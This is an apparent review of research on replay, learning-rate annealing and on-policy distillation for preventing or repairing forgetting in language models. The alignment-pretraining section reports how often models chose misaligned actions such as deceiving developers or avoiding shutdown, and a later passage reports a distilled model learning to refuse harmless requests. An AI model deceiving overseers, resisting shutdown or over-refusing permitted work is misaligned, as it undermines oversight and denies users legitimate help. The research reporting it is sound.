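The largest claim for spaced review comes from Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *When to Review*. They gave every training example, old or new, its own timetable from SuperMemo-2, an algorithm for human flashcards. Each time an example comes up, its perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) determines a grade from 0 to 5. A perplexity below 50 earns a 5, and 5,000 or more earns a 0. After a grade below 3, the example is due again at the next step. Otherwise the gaps are one step, then six, and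 after that each gap is the previous one multiplied by an ease factor. This factor starts at 2.5 and changes after each review by

0.1 − (5 − q)(0.08 + 0.02(5 − q)),

where q is the grade. A 5 adds 0.1, a 4 changes nothing, and a 3 subtracts 0.14. An example that always earns a 4 would return after 1, 6, 15 and 38 steps.

Atreya and colleagues updated TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters, on recent changes to Wikipedia. Accuracy on questions about the older articles fell from 54.3% to 11.7% without replay and to 25.2% with uniform random replay at a 20% share. Always replaying the passages with the highest perplexity gave 27.4%, and scheduling replay with SuperMemo gave 49.0%. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy was 50.2% before the update, 43.0% without replay, 46.2% with uniform replay and 51.6% with SuperMemo. SuperMemo's schedule added only 3.5% to the running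 time of uniform replay.

These numbers are hard to attribute to spacing. In a batch of 512, a 20% share leaves room for 102 old examples, and one pass through the 31,729 new examples takes about 77 steps. The run therefore has fewer than 8,000 slots for 31,729 old examples, so most would never appear, and few would get the second review at which spacing begins to matter. The grades would also vary little. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to a loss of 3.9, well above what such models usually have on ordinary text, so nearly every old article would earn a 5.

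The accuracy scores are also odd. Each question had four options, so guessing would give about 25%, and a score of 11.7% suggests the model had stopped answering in the required form. Changing SuperMemo's replay share from 20% to either 5% or 35% cut accuracy on the old questions from about 50% to under 24%. A gradual protective effect should not change this sharply. With the Llama model, uniform replay lowered the school mathematics score from 77.6% to 6.8%, far below the 38.8% without replay. Each condition had only one training run, as Atreya and colleagues acknowledge, so one or two failed runs could produce this pattern.

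### How far the comparison with human memory holds

Models forget somewhat as people do, often losing old answers quickly at first and more slowly afterwards. Zheng and colleagues' experiment with fictional biographies is one example of the fast early loss.

The causes look different, though. A model's weights don't change between training steps, so it forgets nothing while it is unused. Feng and colleagues therefore used weight movement in place of human time, and they found that the weights move most at the start of each task. That alone could explain why early replay helps. Palit and colleagues also saw lost facts partly return without any replay, which the forgetting curve does not predict.

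Widening the gaps makes sense for people because each successful review makes a memory last longer. None of these experiments tests whether replaying an example has the same effect on a model. Lu and colleagues assume it does in their formula for stability, and they describe the forgetting curve as an inspiration, not a model of how language models forget. Sheikh's results suggest the opposite, since repeating the same solutions made the model's mathematical skill more fragile. The exact human timetable doesn't seem special either, since doubling the day each time did about as well in the comparison by Feng and colleagues.

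For a single run of ordinary length, mixing replay data in evenly is the sensible default. It requires no extra scoring, works with proxy data, and keeps old abilities usable at intermediate checkpoints. In a long run with the original data available, there is some reason to raise the share of replay data as training goes on, as Replay on Demand does. But spaced-review methods lower the share over time, and gains over regular replay have also been reported for them. The two approaches have not been compared on the same model and data, so it is too early to base a training plan on either schedule.

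## Old data in the final learning-rate decay

Developers of large models often save the data they value most for the annealing phase, even though each batch changes the weights less as the learning rate falls. If data is unusually effective in that phase, the phase might also be a good time to restore old skills by replaying old data. Most of the relevant experiments measure how well a model learns new data, so they test this idea only indirectly.

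### Why loss falls as the learning rate drops

Many recent models are trained with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate climbs to its peak over a short warmup, stays there for most of the run, and then falls to zero or close to it. The older cosine schedule starts lowering the rate soon after the warmup, along a curve whose length the developer has to choose in advance. With the newer schedule, the developer can take any checkpoint from the stable phase and finish the model with a short decay.

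Loss falls slowly in the stable phase and much faster once the decay begins. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) explains this by comparing the loss to a steep valley with a river running through it. The model makes lasting progress by moving downstream, but randomness in the batches keeps pushing it up the hillsides. A high learning rate moves it downstream quickly but also keeps it bouncing. When the rate drops, the model settles near the river and the loss falls, revealing progress that the bouncing had hidden.

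A single hillside is enough to see the size of the effect. If the loss at distance x from the river is ½hx², and the gradient has random noise of variance σ², training at a small constant rate η leaves the model with an average extra loss of about

ησ²/4.

Cutting the rate to a tenth therefore removes about nine tenths of this extra loss, even though the model has learned nothing new. The loss on old data can fall for the same reason, so a drop during the decay is weak evidence that replay reduced the loss.

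### What developers put in the decay phase

Meta placed its best and most recent data at the very end of pretraining for Llama 3 in 2024, according to *Straight to Zero* (2025). The open model OLMo 2 had a separate mid-training stage. Its pretraining lowered the learning rate to 10% of its peak, and mid-training lowered it further on a curated mixture, according to Yano, Kiyono and colleagues in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026).

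The decay phase has since become very large. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a run of 20 trillion tokens in which the learning rate fell to a hundredth of its peak over the last 5 trillion. Nvidia chose data for diversity in the first part of the run and for quality in the second. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a decay phase with 1.4 trillion tokens of complex web text, science, reasoning problems and synthetic data. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports that benchmark scores kept improving throughout a 400-billion-token decay phase, in which one version of its 1.9-billion-parameter model also trained on instruction data.

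In current practice, the final learning-rate decay (annealing) mainly introduces new material and replays little old data, so it could cause forgetting as well as reverse it. For example, the models in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) trained first on high-quality web text and then on an annealing mixture of 1.26 trillion tokens. Only 2% of that mixture was ordinary web text, and most of the rest was instruction-style examples, code, mathematics and synthetic text.

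The very end of training may not be the best place for high-quality data. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) measures a finished model's loss on each of its training batches, in the order it saw them. The loss can be lowest well before the end. When different models received the same high-quality data in different tenths of the run, the best result came from placing it where this loss curve was lowest. *Straight to Zero* found that when the learning rate decays linearly to zero, the lowest point comes slightly before the final phase. The model has seen the last batches most recently, but the learning rate is by then so low that they barely change the weights.

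### Replaying old data to learn a new task

In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Suhas Kotha and Percy Liang studied replay in this setting with the unusual aim of finding out whether old data helps a model learn the new task. Their main models had 150 million parameters and trained on 4 billion tokens in total. Only 4 million distinct tokens were target data, which came from mathematical web pages (FineMath), code (StarCoder) or instruction-following examples (Flan). The rest was general web text.

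In the fine-tuning version of the experiment, pretraining and fine-tuning each had their own cosine learning-rate schedule, and the optimizer's running averages of past gradients were reset between the two. In the mid-training version, a single warmup-stable-decay schedule covered the whole run, and the learning rate fell over the last tenth. The total number of steps stayed fixed, so adding replay to the second stage shortened the first.

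Kotha and Liang report the results as data efficiency, which converts a loss into an amount of target data. They first trained reference models on between 4 and 64 million target tokens, mixed evenly into the run, and fitted the curve

L(D) = aD^b + c,

where L is the loss on held-out target text, D is the number of distinct target tokens, and a, b and c are fitted constants. For any other method, they found the D at which this curve reaches the same loss. If a method without replay matches the reference at 5 million tokens and the same method with replay matches it at 9.35 million, replay has made the data 9.35/5 = 1.87 times as efficient. Such multipliers can correspond to modest changes in loss. If b were −0.2, for example, doubling the data would lower the part of the loss above c by only 13%.

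The table shows the best multiplier for each kind of target data. The first column of results uses fine-tuning without replay as its baseline, and the other two use mid-training without replay.

| Target data | Fine-tuning with replay | Mid-training with replay | Mid-training with replay and some target data earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (Flan) | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |
| Mathematics (FineMath) | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
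| Code (StarCoder) | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

The learning-rate schedule mattered more than replay. Without any replay, replacing two separate schedules with one multiplied data efficiency by 2.77 for instructions, 6.37 for mathematics and 9.92 for code. The gain depended on a short decay. For mathematics, lowering the rate over only the last tenth of the run was about 28 times as data-efficient as lowering it throughout.

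Replay also helped two public models with 8 billion parameters, though these were ordinary fine-tuning runs on finished models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct learned to navigate websites from a limited number of human demonstrations. Its accuracy was 32.9% without replay, and replaying general instruction data, as a proxy for its earlier training, raised this by up to 4.5%. Replaying demonstrations from another web-navigation dataset helped less. The base version trained on 200 million tokens of Basque, and replaying public web text improved its accuracy on Basque commonsense questions by up to 2%.

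All these gains are on the new task, so they don't show that a model recovered anything it had lost. Kotha and Liang also measured the small models' loss on general web text, and found that both replay and introducing target data earlier reduced forgetting. But the replayed data was present from the start of the second stage, so this is evidence of prevention rather than recovery.

### When the target data is already familiar

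In the mid-training runs, Kotha and Liang varied the replay share separately from the placement of the target data. If the target data fills a fraction γ of all training steps, and a fraction α of it goes into the second stage with a replay share of ρ, that stage takes up

αγ/(1 − ρ)

of the run. Each run had 1,024 steps, and 32 passes through the target data filled about 32 of them. Putting half of that data in the second stage with 75% replay gives a stage of 64 steps, 16 of target data and 48 of general text. The other 16 steps' worth is spread thinly over the first 960 steps.

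Replay helped most when all the target data came in the second stage. When three quarters of the code data had already been used in the first stage, more replay no longer helped and sometimes hurt. This makes sense if replay works by making the change of data less abrupt, because the change is smaller for a model already trained on some code. Replay should therefore help most with target data that is rare in pretraining, which is why Kotha and Liang chose Basque and web navigation for the larger models.

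They suggest two reasons why replay might help. Loss jumps during the first few steps of fine-tuning, and replay slightly reduces the jump. The model may also overfit to its few target examples. In a simple linear regression with 400 dimensions, a model fitted to a few noisy new points did worse than guessing, and adding old points reduced the error considerably.

### How the learning rate changes the answer

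In the mid-training runs, part of replay's benefit could also come from moving the target data to steps with a higher learning rate. Without replay, the target data filled the last 32 steps and the learning rate decayed over about the last 102, so the model learned that data at an average of about 16% of the peak rate. A replay share of 50% doubles the length of the stage, which raises the average to about 31%.

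*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tests this directly, in more than 250 runs. In the main experiments, a 630-million-parameter model pretrained on 200 billion tokens of web text was trained on another 21 billion tokens, of which 10%, 25% or 48% were mathematical text. At each percentage, only the order of the old and new data changed. One schedule put all the mathematics in a final stage with no web text, and others introduced it earlier, mixed with web text.

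Mixing gave a lower loss on mathematics than the pure final stage when the learning rate fell throughout the 21 billion tokens. The pure final stage gave the lower loss when the rate stayed constant or began to decay only when the mathematics entered. Switching from a falling to a constant rate also reversed the result in a 3-billion-parameter model that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

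The sum of the learning rate over all steps spent on new data roughly measures how much the model can learn from that data. Suppose new data makes up a tenth of a run and the rate falls linearly from 1 to 0. If the new data is spread evenly, the sum is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 times the run's length. If it all comes in the last tenth, where the rate averages 0.05, the sum is 0.005 times the run's length. At a constant rate of 1, both arrangements give 0.1, but the order still matters because random noise keeps disturbing what the model has learned only from the new data, and only more new data corrects this.

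The best schedules kept the learning rate high after mathematics data was added and lowered it only near the end. In all 19 comparisons of decay length, the best decay covered the last 10% to 40% of the period that included new data.

This probably explains part of Kotha and Liang's mid-training gain, but not their fine-tuning gain, because in fine-tuning the second stage had its own learning-rate schedule, which lengthened with the stage. Overfitting is a more plausible explanation for the fine-tuning gain. Their models could train on the target data 64 times, whereas the later study used each mathematical text at most once.

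The later study also found that loss on web text was higher after a final stage of only mathematics than after one that mixed in web text, whether the learning rate was constant or steadily falling. The models had trained on the same total amount of web text in each case, so the difference came from the order. Keeping old data in the final stage therefore prevented some forgetting.

### Fine-tuning from a checkpoint before the decay

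Developers usually release a model after its decay has finished, so anyone who fine-tunes it has to raise the learning rate again. Kotha and Liang think their two-schedule runs did so much worse probably because of this and the loss of the optimizer's running averages. Their comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the shape of the schedule changed too. They advise starting from a checkpoint saved before the decay, and ask developers to release such checkpoints along with the optimizer's state.

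Yano and colleagues provide more direct support. They pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters under several learning-rate schedules, then fine-tuned each on the same instruction data, searching for the best fine-tuning rate each time. The models pretrained without learning-rate decay had higher pretraining losses, by 0.07 and 0.13 respectively, but after fine-tuning they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points above the best of the others, averaged over three benchmarks. When the learning rate also stayed constant through a mid-training stage, the advantage was 0.8 and 1.1 points.

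Yano and colleagues found that the models trained without a decay were in flatter regions of the loss landscape, where the same change in the weights raises the loss less. That might also make them forget less during fine-tuning. But the scores measure the fine-tuned models' overall performance, not how much they retained from earlier training. Most firms would also find the advice hard to follow, since they can only use the checkpoints that developers publish.

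### Early exposure compared with later replay

A developer who controls pretraining can also mix the fine-tuning data into it from the beginning. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), Christina Baek and colleagues tested this by pretraining models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, with up to 5% taken from a specialised collection of about 300 million tokens, and then fine-tuning them on that collection. The collections covered chemistry, symbolic music and mathematical proofs.

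Early exposure lowered the final loss on the specialised text by 0.8% to 2.0%. The models also forgot less general knowledge, because they began fine-tuning with some knowledge of the subject and needed to adapt less. On music, a 10% replay share during fine-tuning helped a model that had never seen the music data, but it still did much worse than a model with early exposure and no replay. Raising the share to 20% slowed overfitting further, but the model with early exposure still did better.

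Small collections of domain data can work better when added late in training, although DatologyAI, which published the work, advises developers to add domain data as early as possible. A 1% share of 200 billion training tokens is 2 billion, so a model would see a collection of 30 million tokens about 67 times, and this repetition caused overfitting. Adding the same collection at 1% of only the last 20 billion tokens meant about seven passes and worked better. With only 3 million tokens of music, even the late version overfitted badly.

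These findings agree with Kotha and Liang's, whose models also did better on instructions and mathematics when they were trained on some target data early. A firm that downloads a finished model cannot add that data early, so replay is the practical choice. Early exposure can reduce later damage for a firm that trains its own model, provided it has enough data to avoid heavy repetition.

### Alignment data near the end of training

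The same question of timing arises for alignment data, which is text that encourages a model to behave as its developers intend. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) generated documents about AI systems that face a tempting but harmful option and choose a safe one. They added these documents at different stages of training to 6.9-billion-parameter models, which trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mid-training data.

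In each test scenario, the models chose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving developers or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before and after identical post-training.

| When the documents were added | Tokens of documents | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
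| Mid-training only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Extra stage after mid-training | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |

The extra stage lasted 1 billion tokens, half of them replayed from the mid-training data. It changed the base model most and used a tenth as many alignment tokens as adding them throughout training. Documents about misaligned AI systems also had their largest effect in this stage, raising the rate to 73.5%, so late data can also do harm. Post-training removed the advantage of late placement, although the extra stage still did nearly as well as adding documents throughout.

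The experiment doesn't show that a falling learning rate was responsible. In the extra stage, the rate first rose back to its mid-training peak, then fell to zero. In mid-training, the models generally reached their final misalignment rates fairly early, while the learning rate was still high. The result may be due to how recently the models saw the documents rather than to the decay.

Further fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python code barely changed the misalignment rates. But fine-tuning on narrowly harmful advice made the models broadly misaligned, including the one that had seen good documents throughout training. Tice and colleagues did not include the late-stage versions in that test. The models trained on the good documents averaged 2 to 4 points lower on general benchmarks.

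Other evidence favours starting sooner. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared models that were first given refusals and safer rewrites of harmful text at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, or after 60%. With ordinary text generation, starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest base models. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the model that started at 20% was the safest. However, models that started later also saw less safety data, and no model received it only in the final decay.

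Adding alignment data near the end of training can therefore improve an existing base model with little compute, and it lets developers try several versions without repeating pretraining. There isn't enough evidence to justify moving all the alignment data to the end.

### What would show that annealing repairs damage

A test of repair has to begin with a damaged model. A developer could fine-tune at a constant learning rate until some old skills had clearly declined, save that checkpoint, and continue from it in four ways:

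| Final phase | Data | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | Old | Falling |
| B | Old | Constant |
| C | New | Falling |
| D | New | Constant |

Comparing A only with the damaged checkpoint would mix up two effects, because the falling rate can lower old-data loss by itself. Instruction following can also partly recover as the rate decays. If each letter stands for the final score on the old skills, the extra benefit of combining old data with a falling rate is

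(A − B) − (C − D).

Suppose the damaged model scores 50, and the four runs end at 70 with both old data and decay, 62 with old data at a constant learning rate, 55 with decay alone, and 50 with neither. Old data alone restores 12 points and decay alone restores 5. Together they restore 20, which is 3 more than the sum of their separate effects.

Actual training runs often change several things at once. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil language model whose training loss dropped when the decay began, just as the data changed and the passages got longer. The model's developers note that the loss curve can't show which of the three changes caused the drop. A repair test would need the same passage length and number of tokens in all four runs. A falling learning rate also moves the weights less in total than a constant one, so the test needs another run on old data, at a lower constant rate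 with the same sum of learning rates as the decaying run.

The developer should also run phase A on an undamaged copy of the model. If that copy improves as much as the damaged model, both are learning something new from the old data, and the damaged model is still as far behind as it was after fine-tuning. As in any repair experiment, the tests should cover old questions that were not replayed and measure how much of the target knowledge remains. The developer should also compare phase A with a run that mixes in the same old examples evenly from the start. If that run preserves the old skills equally well, there is little reason to let the damage happen and repair it later.

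## Repairing lost skills in a separate stage after fine-tuning

If a firm discovers the damage only after fine-tuning, the safest choice is probably to fine-tune the original model again with old data mixed in. If it can't afford a second run, it needs a repair stage. The most promising method is to use a copy of the original model to correct the damaged one.

### An assistant trained on company documents

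*On-Policy Distillation*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in October 2025, is the best-known test of this method. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents and still followed instructions well. It started with Qwen3-8B, a public chat model with 8 billion parameters, and tracked the model's scores on questions about the documents and on IF-eval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

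| Model | Company knowledge | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70:30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

The chat data in the third row was self-generated replay, used to prevent skill loss. Thinking Machines took prompts from Tulu 3, a public collection of chat and instruction data, and had the original Qwen3-8B answer them. Answers from the larger Qwen3-32B protected the model's chat skills less well. No mixture of documents and chat kept the full 85%. Using a LoRA adapter didn't solve the problem either, because the model learned less about the company and still lost some of its ability to follow instructions.

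After fine-tuning, Thinking Machines distilled the original Qwen3-8B into the damaged model, using Tulu 3 prompts and no company documents. The model regained four of the six points it had lost. The chat data replayed during fine-tuning accounts for 34 points of the difference between the documents-only model and the final one, and distillation accounts for four. Thinking Machines reports no attempt to repair the documents-only model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a repair stage could have replaced the chat data.

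The company knowledge score also rose by five points during the repair, which is surprising because the teacher could answer only 18% of those questions. The model had probably already learned the relevant facts and became better at using them in its answers, since the repair is very unlikely to have taught it new ones. Some of the rise could also be chance, since the company reports only one score for each model.

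### How on-policy distillation works

Training is on-policy when the model learns from text it has just written itself. In a repair stage, the original model then scores that text:

1. Draw a batch of familiar prompts. Thinking Machines used 64.
2. Have the damaged model write several answers to each prompt, here four.
3. Run the original model over those answers and record the probability it gives to each token, given the prompt and all the tokens before it.
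4. Score each token by how much more likely it was under the original model:

   score = log p_old(token) − log p_new(token)

5. Update the damaged model so that tokens with positive scores become more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely, in proportion to the score.
6. Write new answers with the updated model and repeat.

Averaged over the tokens that the damaged model might write next, the score is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, which Riemer and colleagues used as a penalty:

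D_reverse = Σ p_new(v) log [p_new(v) / p_old(v)].

Lowering this divergence moves the damaged model towards the original.

In the earlier weather example, fine-tuning changed the probabilities of "sunny", "cold" and "wet" from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

| Word the damaged model writes | How often | Score |
|---|---|---|
| sunny | 20% | 1.10 |
| cold | 30% | 0 |
| wet | 50% | −1.61 |

The average score is −0.59, so the reverse KL divergence is 0.59. Training makes "wet" less likely and "sunny" more likely. Once the two models assign the same probabilities, every score is zero and the updates stop.

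Distillation is fast because each answer receives hundreds of scores, whereas reinforcement learning often gives one reward for the whole answer. In a separate test, Thinking Machines improved a base model's mathematics with 70 steps of reinforcement learning, then used the improved model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy caught up with its teacher in fewer than ten steps. This test taught a new skill, but restoring a lost one should be at least as easy if the damaged model still has most of what the skill requires.

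However, on-policy distillation scores only what the damaged model writes. If fine-tuning had cut the probability of "sunny" to one in a million, the model would almost never write the word, so it would almost never receive the score that directly raises that probability. The method should therefore work better for skills that fine-tuning has suppressed, like the reasoning that Sheikh restored in five updates, than for facts that fine-tuning has overwritten.

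### Why the prompts come back but the answers don't

The prompts have to be familiar because the damaged model must attempt the kind of task it has become bad at. Stored answers from the original model are less useful because they show how it continued from its own opening sentences. The damaged model may open differently and reach a point that the stored answers don't cover. In on-policy distillation, the original model scores what the damaged model wrote, including its mistakes. The damaged model's answers also change as the repair proceeds, so a stored set of them would soon be out of date.

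A repair may not need many prompts. Thinking Machines repeated its mathematics test with a single prompt, an exercise about a limit, and had the student write 5,120 answers to it over 20 steps. The student came close to the teacher's score on a competition benchmark. But the test covered one narrow skill, and a firm repairing a chat model would still need prompts for every skill it wants back.

Training a model on its own stored answers with the ordinary next-token loss can even harm it. Thinking Machines had Qwen3-32B answer the Tulu 3 prompts, then trained the same undamaged model on those answers this way. Instruction following fell at every practical learning rate. The gradient of this loss on a model's own text is zero only on average, so each batch still moves the weights a little, and the model then trains on text that a slightly different model wrote.

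This seems to contradict Shi and colleagues, who replayed chat models' own answers with the same loss and prevented about nine tenths of the damage. The starting point explains much of the difference. Their models would have lost 28 points without replay, so the benefit of correcting that drift far outweighed the small harm from the noise replay adds. When a model has not drifted, replay adds only the noise. Both effects appear in the company-documents experiment, where a 30% share of the model's own answers raised instruction following from 45% to 79%, but even training on chat data alone did not keep it at 85%.

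The measured result also depends on the learning rate, the loss and the test. Thinking Machines kept the learning rate it had chosen for teaching the documents, and a higher rate turns the same noise into larger changes to the model. Marek and colleagues avoided most of this noise by using a KL loss on self-generated text, and their multiple-choice tests could have missed a small decline in instruction following. A repair meant to recover the last few points should therefore use a loss that compares the model with its earlier version.

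### Repair against prevention at equal length

*Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Qiu, 2026) compared a repair stage with replay during training. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters learned logic, mathematics, code, safety and instruction following, in that order. In each stage a specialist model taught it by on-policy distillation.

One version then went through a repair stage, where the teacher for each subject was the copy of the model saved after training on that subject. Another version had no repair stage but replayed prompts from all earlier subjects during each new one, with the model from the end of the previous stage as the teacher. The scores are averages for each subject, and the last column is the average over all 14 benchmarks.

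| Training | Steps | Logic | Maths | Code | Safety | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay or repair | 104 | 42.7 | 32.7 | 61.2 | 39.3 | 36.3 | 42.9 |
| Short repair stage | 139 | 46.0 | 37.3 | 66.5 | 53.6 | 35.4 | 48.6 |
| Long repair stage | 174 | 46.1 | 37.2 | 66.2 | 52.9 | 34.7 | 48.4 |
| Replay in every later stage | 174 | 45.8 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 53.3 | 35.1 | 49.0 |

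Averaged over two training runs, replay scored within 0.2 points of either repair stage, a difference well within the noise. Doubling the length of the repair didn't help. Waiting until the end to repair lost skills therefore did no lasting harm here, but it required a saved copy of the model from every stage, while replay required only the latest one. Both approaches slightly lowered the score for instruction following, the newest skill.

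The average overstates the gain, because the safety specialist refused most harmless requests that resembled harmful ones and the student learned to do the same. After either repair or replay, the models answered at most 27% of such requests, compared with 95% for the model with neither. When Qiu gave equal weight to refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, the gain from the short repair shrank from 5.8 points to 1.1, and the gain from replay from 6.1 to 1.7. Both methods did recover other skills, with gains of 3.5 and 3.9 points on the 11 benchmarks that don't test safety.

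Part of the original loss was also due to answer format. The mathematics stage taught the model to put its final answer in a box, but MuSR, one of the logic benchmarks, is scored from a line beginning "ANSWER:". After the first three subjects, the model without replay seemed to have lost 7.4 points on MuSR. When Qiu scored the boxed answers instead, the model had gained 2.0 points.

The repair stage adds less when the earlier fine-tuning included more replay. It added 5.8 points after training without replay, 2.5 after light replay and 0.3 after heavy replay. This fits the company-documents experiment, where training with 30% chat data left only six points to recover.

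A firm that has only the original and the fine-tuned model can still protect the new skill by using both as teachers. Qiu describes CaMOPD, a method that alternates three steps on general prompts, where the original model is the teacher, with one step on target prompts, where the teacher is a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model.

### Recovering skills from discarded checkpoints

Reinforcement learning can erase skills within a single run. In *Agentic-OPD*, Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and saved 100 checkpoints during training. The last checkpoint solved 2,808 of the validation questions, but 4,553 had each been solved by at least three checkpoints.

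That gap overstates the forgetting, because no single model ever had all those answers at once and some of the successes were probably luck. A model with an independent 5% chance of solving a question at each checkpoint has an 88% chance of solving it at three or more of 100 checkpoints.

Some of the lost ability could still be recovered. Bian and colleagues used the best checkpoint as the student and repeatedly chose as its teacher the saved checkpoint that solved the most questions the student was missing. They distilled only on the student's failed attempts, and only on questions where the teacher succeeded more often than the student. This restriction matters because most of the teachers were worse than the student overall. Average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 35.6% to 38.4%. Two other Qwen models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, gained 2.6 and 7.4 points.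 But the smallest model fell from 35.8% to 34.3% on one benchmark while improving on the other six.

### Earlier checkpoints as teachers in released models

Large models can also lose skills when developers train them for one skill after another. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes a final stage meant to recover skills lost during a sequence of reinforcement-learning stages. The final checkpoints of the earlier stages serve as teachers, and the prompts come from each teacher's training set. The token score is the same difference of log probabilities that Thinking Machines used. Because computing this score doesn't require comparing several answers to the same prompt, one answer per prompt is enough.

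Nvidia put a similar stage in the middle of training instead. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that benchmark scores kept fluctuating as the model moved from one reinforcement-learning environment to the next, even with a carefully chosen order. Nvidia therefore picked the checkpoint with the best validation score in each category and distilled those checkpoints into one model. The checkpoints all came from the same run, so they shared a vocabulary with the student model, which made token-by-token scoring simple.

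*Nemotron 3 Ultra* uses the technique mainly to combine new skills. Nvidia first prepares a general student, then trains specialist teachers from it and distills them into the student. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, count more than ten teachers and two rounds of distillation. The specialists have skills the student never had, so most of this distillation adds skills rather than repairing lost ones. In areas without a specialist, however, an earlier version of the student serves as the teacher, according to Qiu, and this helps prevent forgetting.

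A successor, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), specifies that share. For the Super model, it assigns 90% of the distillation data to four specialists and 10% to what Nvidia calls a self-anchor, presumably an earlier version of the student.

These reports show that developers consider the method worth using at full scale, but give little information about how much it recovers. Qiu points out that neither *GLM-5* nor the reports on combining specialists compare the alternatives with equal amounts of training. Some developers do without the method. Lambert and Timbers note that MAI-Thinking-1, a recent model, was built by combining specialists through ordinary fine-tuning on their outputs.

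### Repairs that use no replay

Distillation requires another training run, so researchers have also tried to repair the model directly. Abro and Tahir delete part of the change that fine-tuning made. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small correcting network and leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) tried to repair the model by undoing the change in the part where they had found the most forgetting, but this failed.

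| Repair | What it needs | Damage recovered | Effect on the new skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abro and Tahir | The original and fine-tuned weights | 81% on average | Kept 97% of the score |
| Tang and colleagues | The original model, 150 general prompts and a generator trained on nine other fine-tuned models | 77% with Qwen, 50% with Llama | Kept 99.5% of the score |
| Han and colleagues | The original and fine-tuned weights, and counts of the tokens in the new data | At most 5% | Full removal cost 8% to 134% of the learning |

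The percentages are not directly comparable, because the models, tasks and measures differ.

Abro and Tahir treat the weight changes from fine-tuning as a mixture of useful learning and random noise. They use singular value decomposition to split the change in each weight matrix into separate directions, each with a size called its singular value. Useful learning should produce a few large values, and noise many small ones. For a square matrix, they keep the directions whose value is more than about 2.86 times the median and delete the rest. If the values were 9, 5, 1, 0.8 and 0.6, the cutoff would be about 2.86 and only the first two directions would remain.

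This takes minutes on one GPU, and some of the recoveries were large. Fine-tuning a Qwen model on medical questions had cut its score on school mathematics from 93% to 1%, and the repair brought it back to about 82%. But of the 41 scores that fine-tuning had barely changed, six were at least three points below the original after the repair. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights repaired nearly as much damage (76%), but lost more of the unplanned improvements that fine-tuning had brought on other benchmarks. For the Llama model, averaging usually gave the better balance.

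The method probably can't help a firm that used a LoRA adapter. A rank-16 adapter changes each matrix in at most 16 directions, so the median singular value of the change to a large matrix is zero apart from rounding error. The cutoff is then also zero, and the method keeps the entire change.

Tang and colleagues worked with adapters. Their correcting network, about 0.13% of the model's size, takes the model's internal states as input and adds a correction just before the output. A gate sets the strength of the correction based on the prompt. The gate should be nearly closed on prompts from the new domain, which explains why the model keeps the new skill almost intact. With the gate always open, general scores rose further but domain scores fell.

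The correcting network doesn't have to be trained separately for each damaged model, because a second network, the generator, produces its weights. The generator works from a fingerprint, which records how fine-tuning changed the model's internal states on 150 general prompts. But Tang and colleagues first had to train the generator on nine other models fine-tuned from the same base, each with its own correcting network trained on labelled general examples. The method therefore still uses familiar data, but earlier and on other models. Much of the correction is also generic. With Qwen, using one shared correcting network for all models reduced the 7.2-point gain by only 2.2 points.

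Repaired models reach 93.4% of the original models' general score, but the repair was less complete than this suggests because the damaged models were already at 82%. Recovery was weakest on the three benchmarks that require a written solution or program, where the damage was worst. Qwen's average on these fell from 53.1 to 22.2 and rose to 40.0 after the repair, while Llama's fell from 34.7 to 5.8 and rose only to 17.2. On the other 12 benchmarks, the repaired Qwen models scored slightly above the original, which suggests that they learned something new about those tasks from the correcting network.

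The failed repair by Han and colleagues involved continued pretraining on text with a very different vocabulary, such as Korean. A model has a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, which helps determine how likely it is to produce that token. When a token never appears in the new text, each training step slightly lowers its probability. The gradients are tiny, but Adam, the usual training algorithm, divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients plus a small constant ε. With a steady gradient of 0.0000001 and the default ε of 0.00000001, the weight still moves at 91% of the full learning rate. The rows for English words missing from the new text therefore drift a long way.

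Raising ε to 0.0001 for these output weights cuts that movement to about 0.1% of the full rate. In seven of the eight models tested, this prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting without any old data, and the models learned the new language about as well. (The eighth prevented even more, but only at a reduced learning rate.)

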